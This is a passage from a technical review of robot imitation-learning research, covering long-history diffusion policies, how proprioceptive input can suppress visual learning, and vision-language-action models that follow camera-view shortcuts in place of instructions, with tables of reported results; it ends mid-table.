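Dashora and colleagues use the vision-language models only during training, to mark the important parts of past and current images. A smaller network learns to compress the whole history into a short code from which those parts can be reconstructed, and the policy acts on a few recent codes. The policy succeeded in 91.5% of runs and took about 50 milliseconds per decision, compared with 200 for the faster version of the keyframe policy.

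### Predicting past actions

*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang et al., 2025) first tested whether modern robot policies still copy the previous action. Its measure, similar to the one in *Fighting Copycat Agents*, is a small network's error in predicting the expert's next action divided by the network's error in predicting the policy's next action. A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions are more predictable than the expert's, as they would be if the policy were copying.

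Regression policies, which output a single best guess, had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies had ratios far below 1, so their actions depended on earlier ones much less than the expert's did. Torne and colleagues conclude that these policies make too little use of the past. However, a robot that fumbles also moves unpredictably, so the low ratio could result from failure rather than cause it.

As a remedy, Torne and colleagues train the policy to predict past actions as well as future ones. Given the observations from t−k to t, it predicts all the actions from t−k to t+h. *Fighting Copycat Agents* did the opposite and erased the previous action from the features. To save memory, Torne and colleagues first train the image encoder on short histories, then freeze it and train the rest of the policy on long ones.

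The table gives success rates for five of their six simulated tasks. Only the last two were designed to require memory.

| Policy | Peg | Tool hanging | Transport | Return block to its start | Long peg task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no history | 79% | 51% | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Diffusion, plain history | 17% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 3% |
| Diffusion, past-token prediction | 89% | 75% | 67% | 98% | 93% |
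| Regression, plain history | 78% | 40% | 51% | 100% | 89% |

On the sixth task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, the diffusion policy without history did best, with 67% against 62% for the policy trained with past-token prediction. On four real-robot tasks, the policy trained with past-token prediction averaged 70% and the policy without history 15%. The policy given history but trained without past-token prediction almost never succeeded on three of the four.

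The last row of the table complicates the explanation because a regression policy with plain history did about as well on both memory tasks as the diffusion policy with past-token prediction. The demonstrations therefore contained enough information for an ordinary training method to learn these tasks. The diffusion policy's failure on these tasks looks like a failure of search.

Sobol Mark and colleagues' results suggest that predicting past actions helps when those actions reveal what the robot needs to remember. On the mug task, it raised success from 5% to 40%, since the arm's past movements reveal which mug the robot has moved. It made no difference in the drawer search, where the arm pulls away in the same way whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed, so its past movements do not reveal which drawers the robot has searched.

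In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) question how much of the improvement comes from past-token prediction. They trained nearly 200 policies and found that the transformer design used by Torne and colleagues performed poorly in most of the simulated tests, even after they enlarged it. With a different network, plain long histories often worked. All their plain-history policies already predicted past actions, as the original recipe for diffusion policies recommends, and removing this prediction had no consistent effect.

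Torne and colleagues had presented freezing the encoder only as a way to save computation, but it contributed to success on most tasks. Sobol Mark and colleagues found the opposite on Fixed-Password, so the effect of freezing probably depends on the task and the network.

Agarwal and colleagues also solved a version of the marshmallow task using plain history. Their policy received 92 past frames and learned from 100 demonstrations. Sobol Mark and colleagues' policy learned from 250 demonstrations but succeeded in 25% of runs. The robots and setups differed, so the comparison does not show which change mattered.

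### Would more demonstrations help?

In several experiments, plain-history policies worked when trained on more demonstrations. Sobol Mark and colleagues had 900 demonstrations of the mug task and used 200 in their main comparison. Adding more at first made the plain-history policy worse, but with enough demonstrations it matched the keyframe policy.

Agarwal and colleagues had a robot push a block to the centre of a table and then back to the side it came from. With 24 demonstrations, policies given long histories did worse than those given short ones, but with 48 they did better. Most of the long-history policies that could push the block reliably also returned it to the correct side, so learning to push was harder for them than remembering the side.

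When demonstrations were scarce, Agarwal and colleagues started with short histories and gradually added longer ones, which raised success to between 1.25 and 2 times that of the best plain-history policy, depending on the task.

In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) removed the limit on demonstrations. Their benchmark, OCBench, replaces the human operator with a script that can generate up to 200,000 steps of robot data per second. The script imitates some properties of human movement by picking random waypoints, speeds and grasps, joining the waypoints with smooth curves, and occasionally making a mistake and recovering. In the unlimited-data experiments, 25,000 new runs replaced the old ones after every 100,000 training steps. The policy received the positions of the arm and the objects as numbers, so it did not have to interpret images.

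Even then, a policy that chose one action at a time from the current state almost always failed, while one that predicted 25 actions at once did well. This is partly because the script follows a plan that the current state does not reveal. When Park and Levine made the script draw a new plan at every step, the gap narrowed but did not close.

Some policies in OCBench also received the previous 24 states, about half a second of movement, because a history should reveal some of the script's plan. These policies had a lower training loss and predicted the script's actions more accurately, but in some cases they succeeded less often than policies without a history. Agarwal and colleagues had seen the same pattern on a peg task with 50 demonstrations, where overfitting was a possible explanation. Overfitting cannot explain the OCBench result, because the data kept changing throughout training.

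Park and Levine leave two explanations open. The policy may have learned to repeat its previous action, or a larger input may give it more ways to end up in an unfamiliar situation. The lower loss is not enough to tell which is right, because recent movement does help predict which path the script is following. Replacing the earlier states with those from another run while keeping the current state, much as Lee did with the drone's inputs, would show how strongly the policy's actions depend on the past.

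In their second experiment, which did not involve history, they trained policies on the same unlimited data but changed the scale of the inputs. One version used scales chosen by hand, and another gave every input the same range. Two more versions then multiplied the position coordinates by 0.1 or 10. Rescaling does not add or remove information, and the training and validation errors were almost identical, but success rates differed widely.

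This result is consistent with a tie in which the scale of the inputs affects which policy training finds, as in the two-cue example. Park and Levine suggest that policies that rely on object positions may handle new situations better than those that rely on joint angles, which can also lead robot policies to ignore camera images. They did not test which inputs each policy relied on.

In one task, the researchers tested how the policies behaved off the script's path. They ran each policy, stopped at the states it reached, and had the script plan again from there. The distance between the policy's action and the script's new action was more closely related to success than the policy's error on the script's own runs. The researchers are fairly confident that the scale of the inputs matters because it changes how a policy generalises to unfamiliar states, though they averaged most results over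 only two training runs.

Both experiments rule out a shortage of expert demonstrations as the cause, but they do not rule out missing states. Even unlimited runs of the script contain only the situations that the script gets into, and its occasional mistakes are not necessarily the ones that a learned policy makes. The results therefore do not contradict Spencer and colleagues, who expect cloning to succeed with unlimited data only if the data cover every situation. OCBench could test for missing states directly, because the script can already supply the right action in any state that a policy reaches. If training on those actions made the history harmless and the scale of the inputs unimportant, missing states would be the cause.

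## Robot arms that track their own pose instead of looking

A robot arm's sensors report its pose, meaning where the gripper is, how it is turned and how far it is open. Many policies receive this data, called proprioception, along with camera images. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) investigated why adding the pose had improved some earlier robot policies and harmed others. In their tests, policies given both images and pose performed 15.8% worse than policies given images alone. Across the eight simulated tasks in their main comparison, adding the pose lowered average success from 72.6% to 62.8%. On real arms, it lowered the number of successes from 76 to 52 out of 120 runs.

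A policy given both images and pose could match the image-only policy by setting its pose weights to zero, so the extra input does not prevent good performance. The problem must be that training finds a worse policy.

### Handing over ten timesteps

Lu and colleagues tested when the two-input policy fails, using a simulated task in which an arm has to pick up a part and fit it onto a base. The image-only policy controlled the arm except for ten consecutive timesteps, when the two-input policy chose the actions from the same observations. The handover did little harm while the arm was moving steadily forward, but much more when the arm had to locate the base or fit the part onto it. Lu and colleagues conclude that the two-input policy uses vision too little when the arm's motion changes, which is when it has to find something.

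Because the image-only policy controls the arm until each handover, the two-input policy's earlier mistakes can't explain the result. But a mistake is harder to undo when the gripper is just above the base than when it is crossing open space, so any weaker policy might hurt performance most at the same moments. Letting a poorly trained image-only policy control the arm for the ten timesteps would test this.

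### How the pose could starve vision

The explanation that Lu and colleagues propose starts from the structure of their network. One branch turns the images into features f_v, another turns the pose into features f_s, and a shared head combines them into an action:

â = (ψ_s(f_s) + ψ_v(f_v))·W + b

Here ψ_s and ψ_v are the parts of the head's first layer that read each branch, and W and b stand for the rest of the head. If a is the expert's action and the loss is the squared error, the gradient for the vision weights ω_v is a product of three factors:

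∂L/∂ω_v = 2(â − a) · ∂â/∂f_v · ∂f_v/∂ω_v

The first factor is the error left after both branches contribute. As the pose branch reduces that error, the vision weights receive less gradient, just as the clock slowed learning of the crust in the two-cue policy. The pose branch is likely to learn first because its input is simple. When a gripper closes, one number in the pose falls from 1 to 0, while only a few pixels change in the image.

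The equation does not fully explain the failure. The error shrinks only in frames where the pose predicts the expert's action. Lu and colleagues say that the pose contains no information about the object. If so, the error should stay large in frames where the arm has to locate the object, and those frames should keep training the vision branch. Either such frames are too rare to train it well, or the pose does help predict the expert's action in them.

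### Slowing down the pose branch

The remedy, Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance (GAP), slows the pose branch's learning so that vision has more error to learn from:

1. Describe each movement in a demonstration by the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening.
2. Cut the demonstration into segments within which the arm keeps moving in roughly the same way. An algorithm chooses the cuts that make the individual steps agree best with the overall movement of their segment.
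3. Train a small recurrent network on these cuts to estimate the probability ρ that each timestep belongs to a change of motion. This replaces abrupt cuts with gradual transitions.
4. Train the policy, but scale down the updates to the pose branch's weights ω_s when ρ is high:

ω_s ← ω_s − λ(1 − ρ)η∇L(ω_s)

The learning rate is η, and λ is 0.3. The vision branch trains as usual. Lu and colleagues apply the scaling only for the first 50 of 100 passes through the data, because applying it longer made the policies worse.

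They compared GAP with three other remedies. One gives the policy information about the current stage of the task. Another adds an auxiliary loss that trains the visual features to predict the next camera frames. The third masks the pose at random during training. The table shows average success over five tasks in the Meta-World simulator and three in RoboSuite, and total successes on six real-robot tasks.

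| Training | Meta-World | RoboSuite | Real arms, of 120 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 77.0% | 65.1% | 76 |
| Images and pose | 67.2% | 55.5% | 52 |
| With task stage | 81.0% | 69.4% | 86 |
| With auxiliary loss | 72.4% | 56.9% | 82 |
| With pose masking | 79.8% | 62.5% | 70 |
| With GAP | 84.8% | 73.9% | 99 |

Masking recovered much of the performance lost when the pose was added, and it beat GAP on one task, pushing an object to a hidden target that never moved. Lu and colleagues attribute masking's lower average to hiding the pose equally often in every phase, including phases where the policy needs it for precise control. They make a similar objection to the auxiliary loss, which favours vision throughout the task. GAP also helped Octo, a pretrained robot model. Octo's average success rate on four tasks was 83% with images alone, 73% with images and pose, and 90% when GAP was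 added.

It is less clear that the gains come from scaling the gradient at the right moments. The published algorithm averages ρ over a random batch of 128 examples before the update. If 30% of timesteps were changes of motion, that average would usually stay close to 0.3, so the pose branch would train at about a fifth of its normal rate throughout. Even this constant scaling might have no effect with Adam, the optimiser Lu and colleagues used. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its size, which cancels a constant factor unless the scaling comes after the division. They also write that a small λ slows the pose branch too little, but in the printed rule a smaller λ slows it more, so the code may differ from the formula. Comparing the method with a pose branch trained at a constant, lower learning rate would show whether the timing matters.

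### Suppressed learning or reliance on pose?

The two-input policy might never have learned good visual features, or it might have learned them but ignored them. To find out which, Lu and colleagues froze the vision branch of a trained policy and trained a new head that received only its features. The new policy succeeded in 61% of assembly runs and 26% of pin-threading runs when the branch came from ordinary two-input training, and in 74% and 41% when it came from GAP training. The gap on assembly was wider when the objects started outside their usual range, with success rates of 45% for the ordinary branch and 69% for the GAP branch.

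The visual features themselves were therefore worse, which is evidence of suppressed learning, but the test does not show what information they lacked. A vision branch trained alongside the pose does not have to encode the gripper's position, so it would perform badly alone even if it located objects perfectly. Training the new head to predict the object's position instead of the action would show whether the features lacked that information.

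Other tests suggest that the two-input policy also relied on the pose. On the assembly task, changing the lighting or the object's colour hardly affected this policy's success rate, but moving the object beyond its training range lowered the rate from about 75% to 62%. The image-only policy's success rate fell more when the lighting changed and less when the object was moved.

The loss curves provide the best evidence that the search failed. With GAP, the loss fell more slowly at first but ended lower than with ordinary training. Both versions had the same inputs and demonstrations, so ordinary training had missed a policy that fitted the data better. Lu and colleagues did not report whether ordinary training would have caught up eventually, so it could have been stuck in a local minimum or just slow to escape.

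### What the pose reveals about the object

In demonstrations, the pose does contain information about the object, because the demonstrator is steering towards it. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured how much policies use this. The policies learned two simulated tasks from human demonstrations and received the object's position as numbers, to which Malili added random noise. A policy can combine this noisy reading with a guess based on the arm's pose. The best weight for the reading is

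α = V/(V + s²)

where s² is the variance of the noise and V is the variance of the error in the guess from the pose. In a task of fitting a nut onto a peg, with noise of 12 mm, the policies responded to the reading only 23% as strongly as policies trained without noise. That is the right weight if the guess from the pose is typically off by 6.5 mm. With V measured at one noise level, the formula predicted the weight at other levels with an average error of 0.025.

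Using the pose in this way lowers the training loss on the demonstrations. If the two errors are independent, combining the sources leaves an error of about 5.7 mm, compared with 12 mm for the reading alone. Camera images also show an object's position imperfectly, so the same may hold for policies that use vision. GAP's lower loss does not contradict this, since a policy trained with GAP still receives the pose and can use it along with the images.

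The pose stops being a reliable guide to where the object is when the policy controls the arm, because it then shows where the policy has been heading, which may be somewhere else. Malili tested this in a can-picking task by adding a constant offset to the pose reading. On the demonstrators' states, diffusion policies trained with 12 mm of noise shifted their estimate by about 25% of the offset. When they controlled the arm, their aim shifted by about 85% of it. All 15 policies that passed Malili's checks followed the offset more closely when controlling the arm than on recorded states.

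In Lu and colleagues' tasks, the gripper also started every run from the same position. A gripper 10 cm forward and 5 cm to the left of that position is probably heading for an object in that direction, so a policy can guess the target from a single pose. The distance from the start also indicates roughly how far the task has progressed. Varying the start would weaken both clues, though the policies received five frames of history and could still have inferred the direction of travel. Lu and colleagues never varied the start, so the effect of fixing it is unknown.

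*Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (Jung and Park, 2026) provides more direct evidence about starting poses. Jung and Park trained policies for a humanoid robot to pick up an apple with the hand on the same side as the apple. In one dataset, each of two starting poses was paired with one apple position, so the pose was enough to choose the hand. One starting pose repeatedly led the robot to favour its right hand when the apple was on the left. Swapping the angles of certain right-arm joints between two starting poses could switch the preference.

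Jung and Park then collected 304 demonstrations from eight starting poses, with the apple equally often on the left and right for each, so the starting pose no longer predicted the apple's side. The resulting policies were much more robust than those trained on the 306 demonstrations with two poses. Adding demonstrations near one weak starting pose raised success there from 30% to 75%.

### Removing the pose altogether

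In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) created a similar correlation by keeping a table at one height. They fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action model, to put a pen into a holder. All 300 demonstrations used a table height of 80 cm, so the gripper's height and its distance from the table always changed together. At that height, policies with and without the pose as input each succeeded in 30 of 30 runs.

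| Policy | Table at 72 cm | Table at 90 cm |
|---|---|---|
| With pose | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| With pose, reported height corrected for the table | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| With pose, random noise in height during training | 24 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Without pose | 30 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Without pose, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

In the second row, the experimenters changed only the reported height, and the policy worked again, so it had been relying on the gripper's absolute height. More varied demonstrations did not solve the problem. A policy that received the pose as input and was trained on demonstrations at ten heights from 75 to 84 cm succeeded in only 12% of runs at 72 and 90 cm.

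Removing the pose from the input worked only when the policy predicted gripper movements relative to the gripper's current position. Policies that predicted absolute positions never succeeded at the new heights, even without the pose, because they could still learn to send the gripper to the heights it had reached in training. Policies that predicted changes in joint angles also failed, because the same change moves the gripper differently depending on the arm's configuration.

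Removing the pose input also helped on harder tasks. When Zhao and colleagues moved the arms of a shirt-folding robot 15 cm sideways, the policy succeeded 18% of the time with the pose input and 83% without it. In the familiar setting, removing the input made almost no difference (100% against 97%).

### Cases where the pose helps

On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, Zhao and colleagues' π0 policies averaged 93.8% success with the pose and 94.5% without it. But *Let It Be Simple* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the pose from a much smaller model lowered success from 99.6% to 18.2% on the tasks that vary the object, and from 85.2% to 2.0% on the longest tasks. The policy without the pose still predicted recorded actions as accurately as the one with it.

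To see whether the failed runs could still be recovered, Chen and colleagues restarted the simulator from moments just before the failed grasps. The policy that received the pose completed 94.4% of these runs, and the one without it completed 5.6%. They suggest that the pose makes the situation easier to interpret once the arm has left the demonstrated path. The larger π0 may be better at inferring the pose from images, but neither study tested this.

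Removing the pose from a policy trained to use it has a different drawback. In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had a real arm running π0 try to pick up a cup, but closed the gripper too early so that it missed. The pose now looked like that of a successful grasp, while the camera showed the cup still on the table. In 46 of 50 trials, the arm carried on to the goal with nothing in its gripper. When the researchers set the pose inputs to zero, it did so in only 17 trials and went back for the cup in the other 33. But success in normal runs fell from 70% to 40%. Some of that drop may come from the zeros, which would be an unfamiliar input to a policy trained with real poses.

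The pose can also be the more reliable input when the camera position changes. *Adapt3R* (2025) describes policies that convert camera images into a three-dimensional scene centred on the gripper. With the camera in its original position, one type of policy succeeded about as often without the pose (91.6%) as with it (91.2%). After a large camera shift, its success rate was 45.2% without the pose and 76.0% with it.

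*How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison on 45 simulated kitchen tasks, in which giving the model the arm's pose helped only slightly on average. Success was 54.6% without the pose and between 55.7% and 57.7% with it, depending on how the pose entered the model. A short history of poses helped more on longer tasks. Success there was 39.0% with eight successive poses and 30.8% with the current pose repeated eight times, so the recent movement itself was useful.

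Some current models barely respond to the pose. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) reports tests with errors of 5 cm and 8 degrees in the reported pose. These errors changed the first action of π0.5, a successor to π0, no more than the model's own random sampling does. Only X-VLA had a large loss, of about 20 percentage points. It outputs absolute gripper positions, so it needs the gripper's current position.

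## Robot models that follow the camera view instead of the instruction

In simulation, Xing and colleagues told three robot models to put a spoon on a towel, and all three reached for a can of Coke instead. The models had learned from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. One sub-dataset contained the spoon task and another contained the can, and the simulated scene matched the sub-dataset with the can.

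Xing and colleagues call the underlying problem fragmentation. Of the 182,158 tasks in the pool, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset. Most sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks, and images from different sub-datasets look different enough to form separate clusters. The camera angle or the look of the table therefore reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from, which narrows down the task even without the instruction.

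### How much a camera view reveals about the task

Xing and colleagues measure this with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the view gives no information about the task and 1 if each determines the other. Their simplest case has two sub-datasets of equal size that share no tasks and no views. Within each, the task u and the view v vary independently. Entropy, H, measures the uncertainty about a quantity in bits. It is 1 bit for two equally likely options and 3 bits for eight.

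1. Identifying a task in the pooled data takes 1 bit to settle which sub-dataset it belongs to, plus the uncertainty that remains within that sub-dataset. So H(u) = 1 + ½[H(u₁) + H(u₂)], and the same holds for v.
2. A view reveals the sub-dataset and nothing else, because view and task are independent within each one. The mutual information I(u, v) is therefore exactly 1 bit.
3. The normalised value is 2I / [H(u) + H(v)]. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, the denominator is 2 + C/2, and the value is 4/(C + 4).

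| Each sub-dataset contains | C | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| One task, one view | 0 | 1 |
| Two tasks, two views | 4 | 0.5 |
| Eight tasks, eight views | 12 | 0.25 |

More variety lowers the value, but the view still carries a full bit of information about the task at every C. The effect also depends on whether the variety is in the views or the tasks. One task filmed from four views and four tasks filmed from one view both give C = 4. In the first case, the view still determines the task completely, so a policy can ignore the instruction without losing accuracy on the recordings. In the second, a policy that ignores the instruction picks the right task only a quarter of the time. But a policy could still use the view to narrow eight tasks to four, and use the instruction only to choose among those four. It would fit the recordings perfectly but fail a crossed test.

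Sharing tasks between sub-datasets reduces the remaining bit of mutual information. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound for this case, which falls to zero once every task and every view occurs in both sub-datasets. The bound is wrong when the shared tasks and views occur at different rates in the two sub-datasets. Suppose one laboratory chooses task A 90% of the time and the left camera 90% of the time, independently, while another does the same with task B and the right camera. Both sub-datasets contain every task and view, so the bound is zero. But 82% of the pooled recordings pair A with left or B with right, and the normalised mutual information is 0.32. The mutual information does reach zero if each task is equally common in both sub-datasets.

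### Breaking the pairing

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, using tasks where an arm moves a bowl to a red plate from different starting positions. They showed one group of tasks only from one range of camera angles and a second group only from another, then swapped the ranges for the crossed test. Widening each range, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced reliance on the camera angle in all three models they trained. The formula does not predict the effect of moving the ranges closer, because they share no angles either way. Xing and colleagues attribute this effect to networks tending to learn high-variance cues first.

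As the training data became more varied, the policies stopped using the shortcut before they learned to do the task well. At some settings, a policy no longer went to the wrong place but still failed to complete the right task, so its success rate remained zero and did not reflect the improvement.

Adding viewpoints made performance worse when each task had its own. MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, dropped to zero success on the crossed test when the experimenters went from two viewpoints to ten in this way. The normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint is 0.46 when ten tasks are split evenly between two viewpoints, and 1 when each task has its own.

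On a real arm, π0 learned to put a tissue bag on a plate from 20 demonstrations filmed by the left camera, and a snack bag from 20 filmed by the right camera. Both bags were always on the table. Human raters then scored runs that paired each instruction with the other task's camera. A run scored 1 if the arm clearly did the task trained with that camera, 0 if it attempted the instructed task, and 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous.

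| Training data | Shortcut score | Crossed-test success |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairing | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object links the two sub-datasets because both cameras filmed it. If each camera filmed it as often as the original bag, a policy that went by the camera alone would pick the correct object only half the time. This does not strictly rule out the shortcut, because the tissue bag still never appears from the right. A policy could fit all the training data by following the instruction for the third object and the camera view for the two bags. π0 did not learn this mixed rule, presumably because always following the instruction is simpler once the network has to use it at all. The figures are rough because each condition had only ten trials.

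The images in the last row come from a model that redraws a photograph from another angle, which directly supplies the missing pairings. Xing and colleagues also swapped objects between scenes by cutting them out of one set of images and pasting them into the other. In one test, a banana and a yellow tablecloth always appeared with one camera, and a watermelon and a bare table with the other. Swapping objects lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 in that test, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation.

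Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, mixed real recordings of cloth folding with generated versions in new surroundings, and found that raising the share of synthetic data did not steadily make π0's predictions more robust. They choose the share before training any policy, using a pretrained image network to measure how coherent the mixed data are. Policies trained on the resulting mixture did much better in unfamiliar surroundings on a real robot.

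### Why a perfect pairing is a tie

Before the third object arrived, the left camera always meant the tissue bag. A policy that already saw the camera angle could gain nothing from the instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, put this as an inequality, in which ℓ is the instruction, a the action and v the image:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information that the instruction and action share once the image is known. For a policy that predicts probabilities, it is also how much the best possible loss falls when the policy receives the instruction as well as the image. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. If every scene comes with only one instruction, the right side is zero, so the left side is zero too, and the best possible loss is the same with or without the instruction.

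Standard robot benchmarks come close to this. Lian and colleagues trained a model on LIBERO with the instruction hidden throughout and compared it with the same model trained normally.

| LIBERO suite | With instruction | Without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites, each scene is used for only one task. The Goal suite has ten tasks in the same scene, and without an instruction the model succeeded about one time in ten, as it would by guessing the task. So recording several tasks in one scene is enough to make the instruction necessary.

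On two large collections of real recordings, the loss was 0.13 without the instruction and 0.08 with it. Lian and colleagues call the two comparable, but using the instruction does lower the loss slightly. They also report that the model without instructions almost never succeeded in an unfamiliar simulator, while a similar model trained with instructions reached 55.2%. Ordinary training on these recordings therefore does not always produce a policy that ignores instructions.

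### Same recordings, different backbones

Gerigk and colleagues had already found a difference between SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1 in their cup-placing test. They then repeated the camera-angle experiment with seven models, using two LIBERO tasks, each with its own camera viewpoint, and testing three distances between the viewpoints.

At the largest distance, π0 went for the bowl position that matched the camera in 99% of crossed trials, and π0.5 in 100%. SmolVLA, which is much smaller, never did, but it failed in other ways and completed only 10% of crossed trials. Replacing its vision-language model with PaliGemma, the one inside π0, made it the most shortcut-prone of the SmolVLA variants. A version with Qwen2.5-VL also had a high shortcut rate, although Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark results of the vision-language models tested, so a strong vision-language model doesn't guarantee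 that the robot will follow the instruction.

Gerigk and colleagues wanted to predict this behaviour without running the robot. Their measure, the action margin, compares the network's internal activity in a crossed situation with its activity in the two familiar ones:

1. Feed the network the first frame of every training run with its own instruction. Average the activity in the last layer at the positions that produce the action. This gives one centre for each familiar pairing.
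2. Feed it the same frames with the other task's instruction.
3. Measure the distance from the resulting activity h to the centre with the same task, c_task, and to the centre with the same camera view, c_cue.

The margin is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

The value m lies between −1, where the activity h matches the instructed task, and +1, where it matches the camera view. If the two centres are 10 apart and h is 8 from the task's centre and 2 from the view's, m is 0.6, and the robot will probably follow the camera view.

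Across the 21 combinations of model and camera distance, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate. In a random pair of combinations, the one with the higher margin also has the higher shortcut rate about eleven times out of twelve. The effective sample is smaller than 21 because the data come from seven models measured three times each. Computing the margin also requires knowing the cue and having examples of both pairings.

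In a transformer, each position gathers information from others through attention. To find where the camera view takes effect, Gerigk and colleagues worked one layer at a time, stopping the action positions from attending to the image, the instruction, the robot's state or one another, and recorded how the margin changed. In the early layers of every model they examined, information from the image pushed the activity towards the camera's task. SmolVLA's later layers used the instruction to pull the activity back, but in the shortcut-prone models this correction was weak or went the wrong way.

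### Task scrubbing

Task scrubbing is the added training term that made SmolVLA-V1 follow the instruction in the cup test by keeping the visual cues unstable. A small classifier looks at the image features before they enter the main network and tries to name the task. The training loss is

L = L_action + w·L_task

where L_task is the classifier's error and w sets its weight. The classifier learns to reduce L_task in the usual way. On its way back into the image features, however, the gradient changes sign, so the features change in whatever direction makes the classifier worse. This resembles the adversary that removes previous actions from a driving policy's features, but here the information survives. A fresh classifier trained after the robot model was finished could still name the task from the features.

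The table gives results at the largest camera distance, before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Crossed success | Followed the camera | Familiar success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA, untrained action module at the start | 4% → 64% | 17% → 0% | 34% → 66% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
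| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The method failed in one of the three π0.5 runs, where the model still followed the camera about 90% of the time. In a second simulator, where the background colour revealed the task, π0.5 followed the background in 39% of crossed trials even after scrubbing, and its success rate in familiar conditions fell from 97% to 57%. For the SmolVLA version with an untrained action module, that rate fell from 95% to 50% in the same simulator.

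Choosing w is a more practical difficulty. Its value ranged from 0.175 to 12 depending on the model and task, and Gerigk and colleagues picked it by looking at crossed-test results from one training run. Developers who don't know which cue their model relies on have no such test, and finding w from familiar pairings alone is still an open problem. The method also needs task labels, and all the experiments had only two tasks.

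A simpler method, in which Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention from the action positions to the image, worked less well. It left the instruction with over 90% of the measured influence on the activity, but π0 still followed the camera in 68% of crossed trials and π0.5 in 79%. Reducing attention to the image therefore does not guarantee that the instruction controls the action.

### Predicting the future without the camera view

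In September 2026, Kim, Kim and colleagues introduced a method that directly teaches the network which visual differences don't matter (*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*). The method first alters short clips from robot recordings, for instance by changing the camera angle, background, lighting or image noise.

1. One encoder learns to give the same output for two altered versions of a clip, and different outputs for different clips. It has to keep what happens in the clip and drop how it looks.
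2. A second encoder learns the opposite. It gives the same output for different clips that share an alteration, so it keeps only the look.
3. The robot model then learns, from the current image and instruction, to predict the first encoder's output for the coming frames. A further loss discourages its description of the present from overlapping with the second encoder's output.
4. The action module receives the prediction and the description of the present. The encoders play no part once training is over.

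Kim and colleagues tested the resulting model on the benchmark from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which alters LIBERO's scenes and instructions. Averaged over changes of camera, lighting, background and image noise, the model succeeded in 69.1% of runs, compared with 57.7% for OpenVLA-OFT, the best of the other models. Most of the lead came from the camera changes, where the model scored 68.4% and OpenVLA-OFT scored 10.4%. OpenVLA-OFT was far better when only the background changed (93.6% against 70.0%) and on unaltered scenes (95.3% against 81.6%).

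The 69.1% measures robustness to changes in the image. It is weak evidence of whether the model follows the instruction, because the model can infer the task from most LIBERO scenes alone. The crossed camera test, in which Kim and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, provides better evidence.

| Training | Crossed success | Did the camera's task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0% | 73% |
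| Plain cloning, with the altered clips as extra data | 2% | 69% |
| Predicting ordinary video features | 0% | 65% |
| Predicting invariant features only | 44% | 6% |
| Invariant features, no prediction | 62% | 3% |
| Full method | 58% | 5% |

The improvement came from the invariant features. Predicting the future, which gives the method its name, contributed nothing here. Results were similar on a real arm, where plain cloning followed the instruction in 29.7% of crossed trials, the full method in 80.2%, and a version that used invariant features of the present in 83.3%. Prediction may help a little with unfamiliar shadows, clutter and moving backgrounds, where success was 82.0% with it and 77.2% without it, but the difference is about as large as the error margins.

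The second row seems to conflict with the result of Xing and colleagues, whose generated views raised success from 0.2 to 0.55, but the two studies altered different recordings. Xing and colleagues redrew the demonstrations that contained the unwanted pairing. Kim and colleagues altered other recordings, so a policy could still identify the task from the camera angle in the two groups of LIBERO tasks. The encoder has already learned that camera angle is irrelevant and carries this over to the new tasks, which the paired demonstrations could not teach.

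### Removing or changing the instruction

Xing and colleagues and Gerigk and colleagues created their pairings on purpose, but several groups have since tested whether publicly released models follow instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) deleted the instruction given to models trained normally on LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of runs (the match with Kim and colleagues' figure is a coincidence), π0.5 in 51.7% and π0 in 18.5%. The low figure for π0 does not prove that it understands instructions, since it had never been trained with an empty one. *InstructMove* (2026) notes that when only one object is a sensible target, a successful grasp does not show whether the model responded to the words.

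So Fang and colleagues kept the familiar scenes and asked for something else that was possible in them.

| Model | Touched the requested object | Touched the object of the old task |
|---|---|---|
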